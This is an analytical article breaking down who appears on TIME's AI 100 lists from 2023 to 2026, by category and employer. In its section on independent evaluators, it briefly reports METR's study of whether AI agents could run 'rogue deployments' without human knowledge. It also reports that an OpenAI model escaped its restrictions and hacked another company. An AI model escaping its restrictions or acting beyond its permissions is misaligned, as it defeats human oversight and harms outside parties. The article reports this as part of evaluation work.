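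TIME's 2024 list includes the actors Johansson and Anil Kapoor, the artist and filmmaker Lawrence Lek, the comedian Willonius Hatcher, and Brownlee. Johansson had objected that year to a ChatGPT voice that sounded like hers, and Kapoor had won a court order in India against the unauthorised use of his likeness, including by AI. The total would be seven with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the professor Ethan Mollick, whom TIME listed as an author.

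The two from TIME's 2025 list are the music producer Rick Rubin and the artist Refik Anadol. The actress Natasha Lyonne counts as a company executive instead. The three from 2026 are Affleck, Hilton and Coerte Voorhees, a writer and filmmaker. Joseph Gordon-Levitt counts under civil society instead.

These counts can change with the wording of TIME's titles. TIME calls Hilton an "Advocate against deepfakes" (fake images or videos of real people, usually made with AI). In 2024, it called Francesca Mani, then a teenager, an "Anti-deepfake activist". The titles mean the same thing, so the only reason to count Hilton as a celebrity and Mani as a campaigner is that Hilton was already famous for something else.

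Even on a generous count, the number of artists and celebrities has not grown since 2023. Among the Innovators it fell sharply after the first edition and has stayed about the same since. The number of really famous entertainers has hardly changed. There were perhaps three in 2023 (Grimes, Wachowski and Brooker), three in 2024 (Johansson, Kapoor and Brownlee), at least two in 2025 (Rubin and Lyonne) and at least three in 2026 (Affleck, Hilton and Gordon-Levitt). The decline has mainly been among artists whom most readers would not recognise and whom nobody complained about.

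TIME does give its artists and celebrities a lot of space. Johansson and Kapoor were on the 2024 cover. For the 2025 cover, TIME gave Anadol more than 5,000 of its old covers to feed into his AI system (TIME, 2025). It also published a long interview with Lyonne alongside the list. This helps explain why critics think of the list as full of celebrities.

### What Affleck and Hilton did

TIME chose Affleck mainly for founding InterPositive. TIME's *Ben Affleck* (2026) describes the company, which builds AI models from footage filmmakers have already shot and uses them to help with postproduction, the editing and effects work that follows filming. In March 2026 Affleck sold it to Netflix for a reported $587 million and became a senior adviser there. He has also signed up to the Creators Coalition on AI, which wants standards that protect creative workers.

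TIME could therefore have printed "Founder, InterPositive" under his name, as it printed Lyonne's company under hers, and he would then count as one more executive of an application company. The Express Tribune grouped him with Mikey Shulman of Suno, which makes AI-generated music, as a sign of AI's growing effect on the creative industries. That description is fairer than headlines suggesting that a film star took an engineer's place.

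Still, Nvidia takes in $587 million about every 13 hours at its current rate of revenue. InterPositive may change how Netflix finishes its films, but it has little effect on how anyone else builds or uses AI.

The case for including Hilton is her campaigning against sexual deepfakes. TIME's *Paris Hilton* (2026) begins with the former boyfriend who published an intimate video of her without her consent more than 20 years ago, when she had little legal recourse. She now lobbies Congress for laws such as the DEFIANCE Act, a bipartisan bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible. In May she and the journalist Laurie Segall released a 14-part TikTok series about Segall's search for the anonymous operator of a notorious deepfake pornography site.

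Axios' *Paris Hilton joins AOC in fight against AI porn* (2026) gives some idea of what her fame adds. In January, she appeared outside the Capitol with survivors and two of the bill's sponsors, Democrat Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Republican Laurel Lee. The event drew a large crowd, but support for new legal protections was already growing because of a surge of sexualised images of women and children, some of them from Musk's chatbot Grok.

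TIME credits Hilton with lobbying for a bill and publicizing it, but not with any change to the law. Many other people have campaigned on the same issue, so her influence, though real, is hard to measure. It also concerns one harmful use of AI rather than the direction of the technology.

### Control, reach and the year's storylines

Sam Jacobs came closer to stating a criterion in 2026 than in his earlier letters. Gizmodo quotes him saying that the editors wanted people who "best represent the year's key storylines" and who, in their opinion, have the most influence in driving them. Gizmodo's article includes no reply from TIME to the criticism, so this explanation, published with the list, is the closest thing to a defence.

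This is a better defence of Hilton's inclusion than of Huang's omission. Sexual deepfakes were one of the year's main AI stories, and she was among the best-known people trying to do something about them. Parker fits in the same way, representing the argument about what data centers consume. An editor who wants to cover many such stories will choose people with very different amounts of power, and not necessarily the most powerful person in each.

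TIME's emphasis on storylines might also explain why it kept some familiar names and dropped Huang. Musk took his company public, Amodei fought with the Pentagon, and Altman had a turbulent year at OpenAI. Nvidia mostly did what it had done in 2025, on a much larger scale. Broadcom's custom chips and Oracle's borrowing were newer hardware stories, and TIME named the people behind both. This is a guess about the editors' reasoning, but it fits the names better than a general preference for newcomers.

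That is still not a very good reason to leave Huang out. Nvidia doubled its revenue in a year while two governments argued over its products, which is a major story. Much of the interest in Broadcom, Cerebras and Huawei also comes from the hope that they can reduce the industry's dependence on Nvidia. Huang has a stronger claim than most people on the list under the second half of Jacobs's test, influence over events.

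The critics' argument is weaker when they compare Huang with the celebrities. The State of AI distinguishes between control over AI and public reach. Hilton has much more reach than control, and nobody has suggested that she rivals Huang in deciding what AI companies can build. But the same is true of most of the campaigners, officials and researchers on the list, and of many founders of small companies. A list based strictly on control would drop dozens of them, leaving mostly executives and a few heads of government.

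TIME could have made room for Huang by dropping almost anyone from the 100, so Affleck and Hilton did not take his place in particular. Josh Payne of Nscale is a better comparison than Hilton, because he is on the list for the same kind of influence as Huang but has far less of it.

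## Researchers and people who work on AI safety and evaluation

TIME gives the title of professor to only one of the 70 people known so far from the 2026 list, Anima Anandkumar of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). At least five others hold university posts, but TIME presents them mainly as founders or directors of something else.

The 70 names include the 65 used to count executives and five others. TIME profiles Beth Barnes, Max Tegmark and Sanmi Koyejo, who test AI systems or work on their risks. The State of AI mentions Alessandra Sala, senior director of AI and data science at the picture agency Shutterstock. Business Today's *TIME100 AI 2026* (2026) adds Ravi Kumar S., chief executive of the consultancy Cognizant. Adding Koyejo and Kumar raises the minimum number of company executives from 51 to 53. Barnes, Tegmark and Kumar were on earlier lists, so at least 16 honorees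 returned in 2026, already matching the 2025 figure.

### How many researchers each list includes

In the next table, researchers include the heads of nonprofit research institutes and think tanks. Professors who work mainly on AI risks or on testing models fall under safety and evaluation instead. The count leaves out Keith Dreyer (2023), who manages data for a hospital group, and Jeff Leek (2025), who manages data for a cancer center.

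| Edition | Names covered | Researchers | Among Leaders and Innovators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 19 | 2 of 48 |
| 2024 | 100 | 14 | 3 of 40 |
| 2025 | 60 | at least 11 | 4 of 48 |
| 2026 | 70 | at least 2 | 1 of 51 |

Anandkumar and Sala are the only researchers among the known 2026 names. The drop from earlier years may be due to the 30 missing names, which are all Shapers and Thinkers. TIME put 17 of the 19 researchers in those categories in 2023 and 11 of the 14 in 2024, and the missing names could include as many researchers as any earlier list.

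The last column of the table is weak evidence that the 2026 list has too few academics. Researchers have never had more than four places among the Leaders and Innovators, so a fall from four to one could easily be chance. The State of AI comes closest to complaining about a lack of academics when it contrasts this year's Leaders with those of 2023, but there were no professors among the 2023 Leaders.

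There was a clearer drop in 2024 in the number of people listed with a professorship or other university post. The Daily Tribune gave such titles for 11 people on the 2023 list. In 2024, TIME gave them for only three: Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, and Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon. Gu counts as a company executive because he had also co-founded the start-up Cartesia.

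Part of that drop comes from how TIME described people. TIME called Ben Zhao "Inventor, Nightshade", after his tool for protecting artists' images from AI companies, but he is a computer science professor, according to the University of Chicago's *Ben Zhao Named to TIME Magazine's TIME100 AI List*. It described Ethan Mollick, another professor, as a book author. Even counting both as academics, the 2024 list had far fewer than the 2023 list.

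TIME also drew more of its researchers from companies that year. Six of the 14 worked for one, including John Jumper of Google DeepMind, who led the team behind the protein-structure program AlphaFold. In 2023 only two of the 19 worked for companies, Kalika Bali of Microsoft and Shakir Mohamed of Google DeepMind.

The number of academics then recovered in 2025, when the list included at least eight professors besides Fei-Fei Li and Stuart Russell, whom TIME listed for other roles. Three of the eight, Cynthia Breazeal, Priya Donti and Regina Barzilay, were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to MIT RAISE (2025), an education initiative that Breazeal directs. Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, was on both the 2023 and 2025 lists (World Economic Forum, *Yejin Choi*). The other four were Mitesh Khapra of IIT Madras, Anton Korinek, Latanya Sweeney and Benjamin Rosman.

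### From critics of AI to people who apply it

The researchers' topics seem to have changed more than their number. Many researchers on the 2023 list were known for criticizing AI products or the companies that sell them. They included Timnit Gebru, Emily M. Bender, Abeba Birhane, Kate Crawford and Deborah Raji. Two more, Princeton's Arvind Narayanan and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor, specialized in exposing exaggerated claims about what AI can do.

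None of these seven is among the 2024 names or the 70 known for 2026. TIME chose researchers with similar interests in 2024, such as Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental impact at the company Hugging Face, but it never again chose such a large group.

The professors on the 2025 list more often applied AI to a practical problem or studied its effects on one part of life. Barzilay builds models that predict diseases such as breast cancer, according to MIT CSAIL's *TIME names Regina Barzilay one of the most influential people in AI* (2025). Breazeal works on how children learn with and about AI. Korinek, an economist, studies how AI may affect the economy, according to the University of Virginia's *UVA professor named to list of most influential people in AI*. Sweeney is closer to the 2023 group. Harvard University's *Latanya Sweeney on Time magazine's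 list of 100 Most Influential People* (2025) credits her with leadership on data privacy and on steering AI toward the public good.

Anandkumar, the only professor in the count, fits the practical group well. Caltech's *Animashree (Anima) Anandkumar* credits her with the first high-resolution AI weather model. It runs tens of thousands of times faster than conventional forecasting systems, and weather agencies now use it. Her methods have also contributed to a new medical device and a cancer drug in clinical trials. TIME, which had already given her an award for such work, says she also applies AI to nuclear fusion simulations and used to be senior director of AI research at Nvidia.

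A university's influence also reaches the list through people who have left it. Princeton University's *TIME magazine's TIME100 artificial intelligence list honors six Princetonians* (2023) counted six honorees that year. Only Narayanan and Kapoor were still at Princeton. Li had moved to Stanford, and Dario Amodei, Eric Schmidt and Richard Socher had gone into business.

### Scientists who run their own companies

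Six of the 2026 honorees are prominent scientists or engineers who have co-founded companies since 2024. They all count as company executives.

| Honoree | First title on the list | Company in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Chief AI Scientist, Meta (2023) | Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs |
| Fei-Fei Li | Professor, Stanford University (2023) | World Labs |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and Chief Scientist, OpenAI (2023) | Safe Superintelligence |
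| Mira Murati | Chief Technology Officer, OpenAI (2024) | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Azalia Mirhoseini | none | Ricursive Intelligence |
| Anna Goldie | none | Ricursive Intelligence |

Li is the only one of the six whom TIME first listed as an academic. LeCun, Sutskever and Murati left senior jobs at Meta and OpenAI, so they already counted as company executives under the same rules. Their start-ups took talent from large AI companies, not from universities, so they don't explain why the list has few professors. Calling Murati a scientist is also somewhat inaccurate, since she became known for managing the development of OpenAI's products.

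Earlier lists also included scientists with companies, such as Andrew Ng and Raquel Urtasun in 2023, Daphne Koller and Andrej Karpathy in 2024, and David Ha in 2025. Investors will now give a famous scientist more money before there is much of a product. Fortune's *Mira Murati* reports that Murati raised $2 billion in the largest seed round (a start-up's first substantial funding) on record, at a valuation of $12 billion. Her company, Thinking Machines, has since lost several prominent employees but has more than 150 staff. So far it has released Tinker, a tool that lets developers customize large AI models.

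Li's World Labs has raised $1.23 billion, at a reported valuation of $5 billion, according to Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li*. Most of that came in February 2026 from investors including Nvidia and the design-software company Autodesk. In July World Labs bought SceniX, a robotics start-up.

Booth (2026), in *Fei-Fei Li*, describes the company's first product, Marble, which turns a text prompt, images or video into a three-dimensional world that a user can move through. It reproduces the depth and layout of a room convincingly, but the world starts to look less convincing when the user goes too far from the starting point. Booth calls it more of a demonstration than a mass-market product, though he notes that AI-generated video was also crude only a few years ago. One likely use is training robots in simulated places before they enter real ones.

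### LeCun's case against scaling language models

TIME's profile *Yann LeCun* (2026) begins with a phone call from Mark Zuckerberg on a Sunday in November 2025. LeCun had built Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR), and word had spread that he was leaving to start a company. Zuckerberg urged him to stay. LeCun recalls that Zuckerberg wished him good luck raising the money and building a product that the market would believe in.

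LeCun announced Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs the next month, and by March it had raised $1.03 billion in seed funding. TIME calls this one of the largest seed rounds in history, although Murati's seed round was about twice as big. LeCun is AMI's executive chairman and still holds a chair at New York University, according to the biographical note in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026).

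LeCun disagrees with most of the industry about how to reach human-level intelligence. A large language model learns from enormous amounts of text, mostly by predicting what comes next. Many AI companies expect that "scaling" these models with more data and computing power will eventually produce human-level intelligence. LeCun considers this a dead end. SBS Swiss Business School's *Yann LeCun Launches AMI to Challenge the LLM Paradigm with World Models* (2026) summarizes his view that language models are very useful for handling text and writing code but lack a structured understanding of the physical world, which language alone can't give them.

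AMI Labs is therefore trying to build "world models", which learn how physical things behave and can predict what will happen to them. LeCun thinks they will make AI much more capable in robotics, self-driving cars and medicine. Li similarly argues that someone could read every book about basketball and still not know how to shoot a free throw.

TIME points to LeCun's record as a reason to take him seriously. He championed neural networks in the 1980s, when most researchers dismissed them. They later became the basis of the current AI boom, and he shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science. His record shows he can be right when most of his field disagrees, but it is not direct evidence about language models.

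The money is not strong evidence either. Investors may put a billion dollars into an unlikely idea if the reward would be large enough, and Nvidia can sell chips to World Labs whether or not Li is right. Barnes's measurements show that language models have kept getting better at long software tasks, but LeCun accepts that they are good at coding. His claim is about whether the same approach can produce an intelligence that also copes with the physical world, and progress in software doesn't settle that.

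AMI Labs has barely started, so LeCun's place on the list depends on his prominence and his challenge to the rest of the field, and TIME could have made the same case for him as a professor.

### Counting the people who work on safety and evaluation

Because "AI risk" can mean almost anything that might go wrong, this count includes only people whose main concern is dangerous abilities, loss of control over AI systems, or how to test for them. People who mostly study bias, privacy or working conditions are counted as researchers or under civil society instead. A broader definition would add at least five people in 2023, including Gebru, Birhane, Raji and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, and would make safety look more prominent on that year's list than on any later one.

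By the narrower definition, TIME named ten safety and evaluation figures in 2023:

- Ian Hogarth, chair of the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, and Elham Tabassi of NIST
- Tegmark, Dan Hendrycks, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Jess Whittlestone and Rumman Chowdhury, who all worked for nonprofits
- Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley
- Jan Leike, who helped lead a team at OpenAI that was trying to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people

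Tabassi, Whittlestone and Chowdhury fit this category least clearly. Tabassi worked on technical standards, Whittlestone on policy, and Chowdhury on public testing of AI products for many kinds of flaw.

The 2024 list also had ten, but only Leike, by then at Anthropic, was returning. The nine new people were his colleague Amanda Askell, Helen Toner, Daniel Kokotajlo, Barnes, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, and four people from the American and British AI safety institutes. At least four of the ten had previously been at OpenAI: Leike, Barnes, Kokotajlo and Toner, who had been on the board that fired Sam Altman in November 2023. Sam Jacobs noted in that year's letter that several top safety leaders had left OpenAI, which raised concern about how fast it and the rest of the industry were moving.

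Of the 60 known names for 2025, only Russell clearly works on AI safety or evaluation. TIME listed him as co-founder of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The 2026 list has at least four such people: Arvind Raman, Zhou Bowen, Barnes and Tegmark.

| Edition | Government | Nonprofit or university | AI company | Listed as formerly at OpenAI | Total | With borderline cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
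| 2023 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| 2024 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 2025 (60 names) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | at least 1 | at least 3 |
| 2026 (70 names) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | at least 4 | at least 7 |

(The table counts Zhou under government because his laboratory has state backing and he chairs a working group for a Chinese standards body.)

### What government testing bodies do

A government testing body examines advanced AI models, ideally before release, to find out what they can do and how dangerous those abilities might be. Its staff might check whether a model can break into computer systems. They then pass the results to the developer or to other parts of government. The body usually can't stop a release, and companies often give it access voluntarily.

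Hogarth's taskforce became the UK AI Safety Institute, one of the first institutes of its kind, in November 2023, two months after TIME named him to its 2023 list. The United States set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST at about the same time.

The two institutes had four people on the 2024 list. Three were from the British institute: Geoffrey Irving, its research director; Jade Leung, its chief technology officer; and Matt Clifford, vice-chair of its advisory board. The fourth was Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the American institute. TIME recognized her for running it and for helping to draft President Biden's executive order on AI (NIST, 2024).

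Raman now holds Kelly's former role on an acting basis while also directing NIST. Perrigo (2026), in *Arvind Raman*, explains that the institute Kelly led is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and has a new emphasis. It still develops and runs tests of the most advanced models, but Raman, a Trump appointee, describes its main purpose as speeding up innovation. He told TIME, "We are not regulatory by any means."

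The emphasis has changed, but the change is easy to exaggerate because the original institute was part of the same standards agency and was not a regulator either. CAISI's testing may matter more now, because the government has become more worried about models with dangerous hacking abilities. In early August 2026 the White House finalized a framework that asks leading laboratories to submit models for testing before release. Participation is voluntary, the details are secret, and national security agencies will do some of the tests.

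TIME put Raman among the Leaders, while Kelly was a Shaper. The difference probably reflects Raman's higher rank, and perhaps the White House's new interest in testing, rather than greater representation of testing bodies. Four people from these bodies were on the 2024 list, including two senior technical staff. Raman is the only one known to be on the 2026 list, and nobody from the British institute is among the 70 names.

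### Zhou and shared tests

Zhou Bowen represents the Chinese side of this work on the list. He directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also develops AI models, so he could equally count as a researcher. Tsinghua University's *Bowen Zhou* also lists him as a chair professor there and the founder of a company called Frontis.ai. TIME doesn't print the company under his name, so he is not grouped with the executives.

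Stokel-Walker's profile *Zhou Bowen* (2026) is almost entirely about safety. According to the profile, Zhou chairs a working group, founded in March 2026, for the Chinese cybersecurity standards body TC260. The group's job is to work out how to measure the risks of the most advanced models. It builds on work at Zhou's laboratory, which has used the same tools to evaluate both Chinese and Western models.

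The laboratory has published one version of its method. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, including Zhou, 2025) assesses risks in seven domains and sorts them into green, yellow and red zones. A common scale lets two governments agree on how dangerous a model is even if they disagree about what to do with it.

Zhou, who spent 15 years at IBM before returning to China, thinks that kind of agreement with the United States is possible. In his view, the two countries don't need identical rules as long as they share testing methods and report incidents promptly. Sharing incident reports could be harder, since they may reveal weaknesses in a country's most valuable models.

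Zhou and Raman, neither of whom is on the list as a critic of AI development, describe the purpose of their work similarly. Zhou says safety is "not a brake on AI innovation" but helps new systems get into use, and Raman says CAISI exists to help the industry.

### Independent evaluators and campaigners

Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. She was on the 2024 list for the same work, but METR has become much better known since then, mostly because of one chart. In *Beth Barnes*, Booth (2026) compares the chart to Moore's law, the rule of thumb about how quickly computer chips improve.

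The chart measures tasks by how long they would take a person. METR gives models software tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. That figure has doubled every four to seven months since 2023. If the trend continues, by 2030 AI systems could do tasks that take people a month.

Skeptics object that the chart covers only software engineering, and that a 50% success rate would be useless in many jobs. They also cite a 2025 study, published by METR itself, in which AI coding assistants slowed experienced programmers down. Barnes told TIME that she is proud of publishing evidence that points in different directions, and thinks people can overrate today's AI while underestimating where it is heading. Both results can be true, because a model can finish long tasks on its own and still slow down an expert who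 knows the code well.

METR also works inside AI companies. In March 2026 it asked several of them for nonpublic information and placed a staff member at Anthropic. It wanted to know whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that current models might already be able to start small or temporary ones. An OpenAI model later escaped its restrictions and hacked another company, and OpenAI is now working with METR to investigate.

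METR's influence is more practical than that of most safety figures on the earlier lists. It can see things that outsiders can't, and OpenAI has a reason to listen to its findings. But METR depends on AI companies' cooperation, although it has been willing to criticize them publicly.

Tegmark, an MIT physicist, puts pressure on the companies from outside. He founded the Future of Life Institute and was on the 2023 list soon after the institute published an open letter calling for a pause in the development of the most powerful models. In October 2025 it published another, calling for a ban on superintelligence, which Senator Bernie Sanders also wants to stop. The companies did not pause after the first letter. But in *Max Tegmark*, Khalid (2026) quotes him as saying that US policymaking has shifted more in three months than in the previous decade, as the public worries about jobs, data centers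 and children's use of AI.

Anthropic came first in the institute's latest safety rankings, with a C+. Tegmark hopes that low marks will push companies to improve. Unlike METR, the institute is judging how companies behave, so the results depend heavily on what the graders think a responsible company should do.

Most of the safety figures on the 2023 list already had institutions behind them. Tegmark, Hendrycks, Yudkowsky and Christiano had all founded or run organizations by then, and Hogarth led a government taskforce. The State of AI argues that the skeptics on the 2023 list were researchers worrying in public, while those on the 2026 list have institutions behind them. This describes the safety figures poorly, though it may be true of senators and union leaders.

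### People who could count as safety figures

Some company executives also work mainly on safety, and moving them into this group changes the totals. The most obvious case is Sutskever, whose company, Safe Superintelligence, is named for its stated aim. TIME's *Ilya Sutskever*, from the 2024 list, called it at least the third company, after OpenAI and Anthropic, that industry insiders had founded in the belief that they could build superintelligent AI more safely than their competitors. TIME observed that the race had sped up each time, which is a good reason not to equate his company with an independent testing group.

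Jack Clark of Anthropic has moved closer to the safety group. He was head of policy in 2023, and in March 2026 he left that job to run the Anthropic Institute, a new part of the company meant to publish what Anthropic knows about coming changes in AI so that others can prepare. TIME reports that Clark soon announced that "recursive self-improvement", in which AI develops better AI without human involvement, could be two years away. He wanted policymakers to start considering unusual options. He bases his warning on evidence that few outsiders have, but he also co-founded one of the companies whose work he is warning about.

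TIME named Chris Olah, Askell and Leike in 2024, when all three worked at Anthropic. Olah studies what happens inside neural networks, which is usually considered safety research, but he counts as an executive because TIME described him as a co-founder. Askell and Leike count as safety figures.

Koyejo could be placed in any of three groups. TIME lists him as co-founder of Virtue AI, a security start-up, and he also runs a Stanford laboratory that studies how to measure AI systems. His main concern, according to Khalid (2026) in *Sanmi Koyejo*, is that a model can do well on a standard test and much worse in daily use. He wants a hospital or a school district to be able to find out, with a margin of error, whether a test result means anything in its own setting. In June, Meta announced that it had hired him and his co-founders, and he will help shape FAIR, the laboratory that LeCun built.

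Counting Sutskever and Clark would bring the 2023 total to 12, and counting Sutskever and Olah would bring the 2024 total to 12 as well. The two possible additions for 2025 are Navrina Singh, whose company Credo AI sells software for managing AI risks, and Joanne Jang, whom TIME described as OpenAI's head of model behavior. For 2026, counting Sutskever, Clark and Koyejo would raise the minimum from four to seven.

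Yoshua Bengio counts as a researcher, but he has become one of the best-known people warning about AI, so the safety count for each of the first three editions could be one higher.

### Did the safety group shrink?

It is too early to say that TIME chose fewer safety figures in 2026, because only four are known and 30 names are missing. In 2023 and 2024, all the safety figures were Shapers or Thinkers, and they made up between a sixth and a fifth of those two categories. At the same rate, the missing names would include five or six more, for a total of nine or ten. This estimate is rough, but the four known names are consistent with no change.

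There is better evidence of a change in the kinds of employers represented in this group. In 2023, seven of the ten worked for nonprofits or universities. In 2024, only two clearly did, and four worked for or advised governments. Of the four known for 2026, two work in government and two work for nonprofits. None of the four works for a company that builds leading models, although Clark and Sutskever do.

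OpenAI is the clearest example. Its 2023 honorees included Leike, an AI safety specialist, and Sutskever. None of its three known 2026 honorees works mainly on safety.

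## Policymakers, unions and civil society

Two of the people known so far from the 2026 list are policymakers, compared with five in 2023. They are Senator Bernie Sanders and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. At least four other 2026 honorees speak for unions, campaigns or nonprofits, compared with 12 in 2023.

| Edition | Policymakers | Labor and civil society figures | People not yet placed in any group |
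|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 12 | 1 |
| 2024 | at least 6 | at least 2 | about 20 |
| 2025 | at least 4 | at least 2 | about 40 |
| 2026 | at least 2 | at least 4 | about 30 |

Only the 2023 row is complete. The 2025 row covers 64 names. The 2026 row covers 71, up from 70 with the addition of TIME's *Hank Green* (2026). Green is best known for his educational videos and probably belongs with the celebrities.

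Executives, researchers, safety figures and artists took 72 places on the 2024 list. At least eight of the remaining 28 people belong in this table. If most of the other 20 do too, policymakers and civil society figures together had more places in 2024 than in 2023, when they had 17. This would fit the growth of the Shapers category in 2024.

The missing names for 2025 and 2026 could include many more people from both groups, so neither row is evidence of a decline. Among the Leaders and Innovators, where the names are complete, there were no policymakers in 2023, three in 2024 and none in 2025 or 2026.

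### Which policymakers TIME chose

| Edition | Ministers, regulators and other officials | Legislators |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Audrey Tang, Omar Al Olama, Margrethe Vestager | Anna Eshoo, Ted Lieu |
| 2024 | Gina Raimondo, Lina Khan, Zhuang Rongwen, Ashwini Vaishnaw, Faisal Al Bannai, Amandeep Singh Gill | none known |
| 2025 | David Sacks, Henna Virkkunen, Clara Chappaz | Chris Murphy |
| 2026 | Doreen Bogdan-Martin | Bernie Sanders |

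In 2023 Tang was Taiwan's minister of digital affairs and Al Olama was minister of AI in the United Arab Emirates. Vestager was an executive vice president of the European Commission, which had proposed the European Union's AI Act. Eshoo and Lieu were Democratic members of the US House of Representatives.

The 2024 officials had a wide range of powers. Raimondo ran the US Commerce Department, which controls exports of AI chips and oversees NIST. Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, and Zhuang ran China's internet regulator. Vaishnaw was India's minister for railways and information technology (India TV, 2024). Al Bannai led government-funded technology research in Abu Dhabi. Gill was the UN's technology envoy, and TIME (2024) published an in-depth piece on him alongside the list.

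A seventh official may belong in the 2024 row. Bawaba AI, a small news site, puts Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed on that year's list. He is the Emirati national security adviser but also chairs the AI company G42, so he could count as an executive instead.

Sam Jacobs named three officials in his letter for the third edition. TIME (2025) grouped Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", and Virkkunen, of the European Commission, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as people deciding how to spend the money going into AI. It put Chappaz, a French minister, among the people warning about the technology. The 2025 list probably included more officials than the table shows, since *The Europeans who made Time magazine's most influential people in AI* (Desmarais, 2025) mentioned "several EU leaders" on it.

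Bogdan-Martin is the only known 2026 honoree from an international body. The Express Tribune describes her work as partly about the digital divide (the gap between people with and without good internet access) and about letting more countries take part in developing AI. The ITU can agree technical standards and bring governments together, but it can't regulate an AI company. Gill had a similar role in 2024, so the UN's presence on the list isn't new.

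Counting Arvind Raman here, instead of with the safety figures, would raise the 2026 minimum from two policymakers to three.

### Where Pope Leo XIV belongs

The Pope fits none of the groups well. As head of state of Vatican City, he is literally a policymaker, but few people live under its laws and TIME did not choose him for making them.

TIME listed Pope Leo XIV among the Thinkers. According to America Magazine (2025), TIME said he had chosen his name partly in response to AI. The name is a tribute to Leo XIII, who was pope during the Industrial Revolution and attacked an economic system that he thought turned workers into commodities. Leo XIV's reason for being on the list is therefore close to a union leader's. He counts here as a civil society figure because he speaks for a large organization that is neither a company nor, for most purposes, a government.

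The only other civil society figure known from the 2025 list is Ana Helena Ulbrich, co-founder of NoHarm, a Brazilian nonprofit whose software checks prescriptions for mistakes. Counting the Pope as a policymaker would leave only Ulbrich in the civil society group and raise the number of policymakers to five.

### Officials who run AI policy and politicians who oppose the industry

None of the five policymakers on the 2023 list opposed the AI industry the way Sanders does. Vestager had fought large technology companies over competition, and Eshoo and Lieu wanted AI legislation, but all of them expected companies to keep developing AI under better rules.

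In 2024, Khan came closest to saying that the technology itself should stop, but she was worried mainly about a few companies controlling the market. That January, the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their investments and partnerships.

In 2025, a year before it named Sanders, TIME named a politician with a more hostile message, Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut. That June, Murphy had published an essay accusing the leading AI companies of a "fraud" on the American people. Perrigo (2025), in *TIME100 AI 2025*, quotes him calling their talk of ethical AI "just whitewash". Murphy thought the race to release artificial general intelligence could cause mass job losses and social upheaval. He wanted more regulation and oversight, whereas Sanders wants to ban some kinds of AI.

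Politicians who clearly oppose the industry appear only in the last two editions, with at least one in each. This suggests some movement toward such politicians, but one person a year is thin evidence of a trend, and it doesn't show that opponents have replaced officials. Three of the four policymakers known from 2025 were running or carrying out policy, and the roughly 30 names missing from 2026 could easily include a few more ministers.

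### Labor and civil society

The 12 labor and civil society figures on the 2023 list were a mixture. Eight of them campaigned or spoke for other people:

- Meredith Whittaker, president of Signal, which belongs to a nonprofit foundation
- Richard Mathenge, an organizer of the African Content Moderators Union
- Kelly McKernan, an artist suing AI image companies
- Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League
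- Sneha Revanur of the youth group Encode Justice, who was 18
- Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology
- Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups
- Nina Jankowicz of the Centre for Information Resilience

The other four ran or funded charitable work. They were Manu Chopra of Karya, which pays people in rural India to produce data for training AI; Romesh and Sunil Wadhwani of Wadhwani AI; and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Schmidt is included here because TIME listed him as co-founder of Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organization, though he is an unusual fit for civil society.

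McKernan could also count as an artist, since that is the title TIME printed. This section includes McKernan because the case, which began in January 2023, is a proposed class action on behalf of many other artists. Moving McKernan would reduce the total to 11.

The two known from 2024 are Cari Tuna, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and Francesca Mani, an anti-deepfake activist who was 15 at the time. The 2024 count is so incomplete that the drop from 12 to two means very little.

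In 2026 the four are Liz Shuler, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, Danielle Boyer and Utkarsh Saxena. Boyer and Saxena, both listed as Innovators, build technology and have more in common with Chopra in 2023 than with the campaigners. Boyer, an Ojibwe inventor, founded The STEAM Connection, a nonprofit that gives robotics kits to Indigenous students and develops small robots that teach Indigenous languages. Saxena's nonprofit, Adalat AI, makes transcription software for Indian courts.

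### Liz Shuler and the AFL-CIO

Shuler is president of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. Its 65 member unions represent nearly 15 million workers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026). In the April speech quoted in that title, she said employers were bringing AI into every industry without enough oversight, and asked for laws to protect workers' safety, privacy and jobs.

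TIME's profile of Shuler is mostly about elections. In February 2026, labor leaders warned California Governor Gavin Newsom that his opposition to AI regulation could cost him their support if he ran for president in 2028. Shuler also set out to get 16 million union members to vote in the midterm elections, two million more than in 2022, and to make union support for politicians depend on their answers to AI-related job losses. The target is larger than the AFL-CIO's membership, so it presumably includes members of other unions.

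TIME says the pressure "seems to be working". Less than four months after the warning, Newsom signed an executive order telling state agencies to develop new policies, gather data and look for early signs that AI is disrupting jobs. The timing makes it plausible that the unions helped, although TIME gives no direct evidence that they caused the order. The order also does much less than the regulation they wanted.

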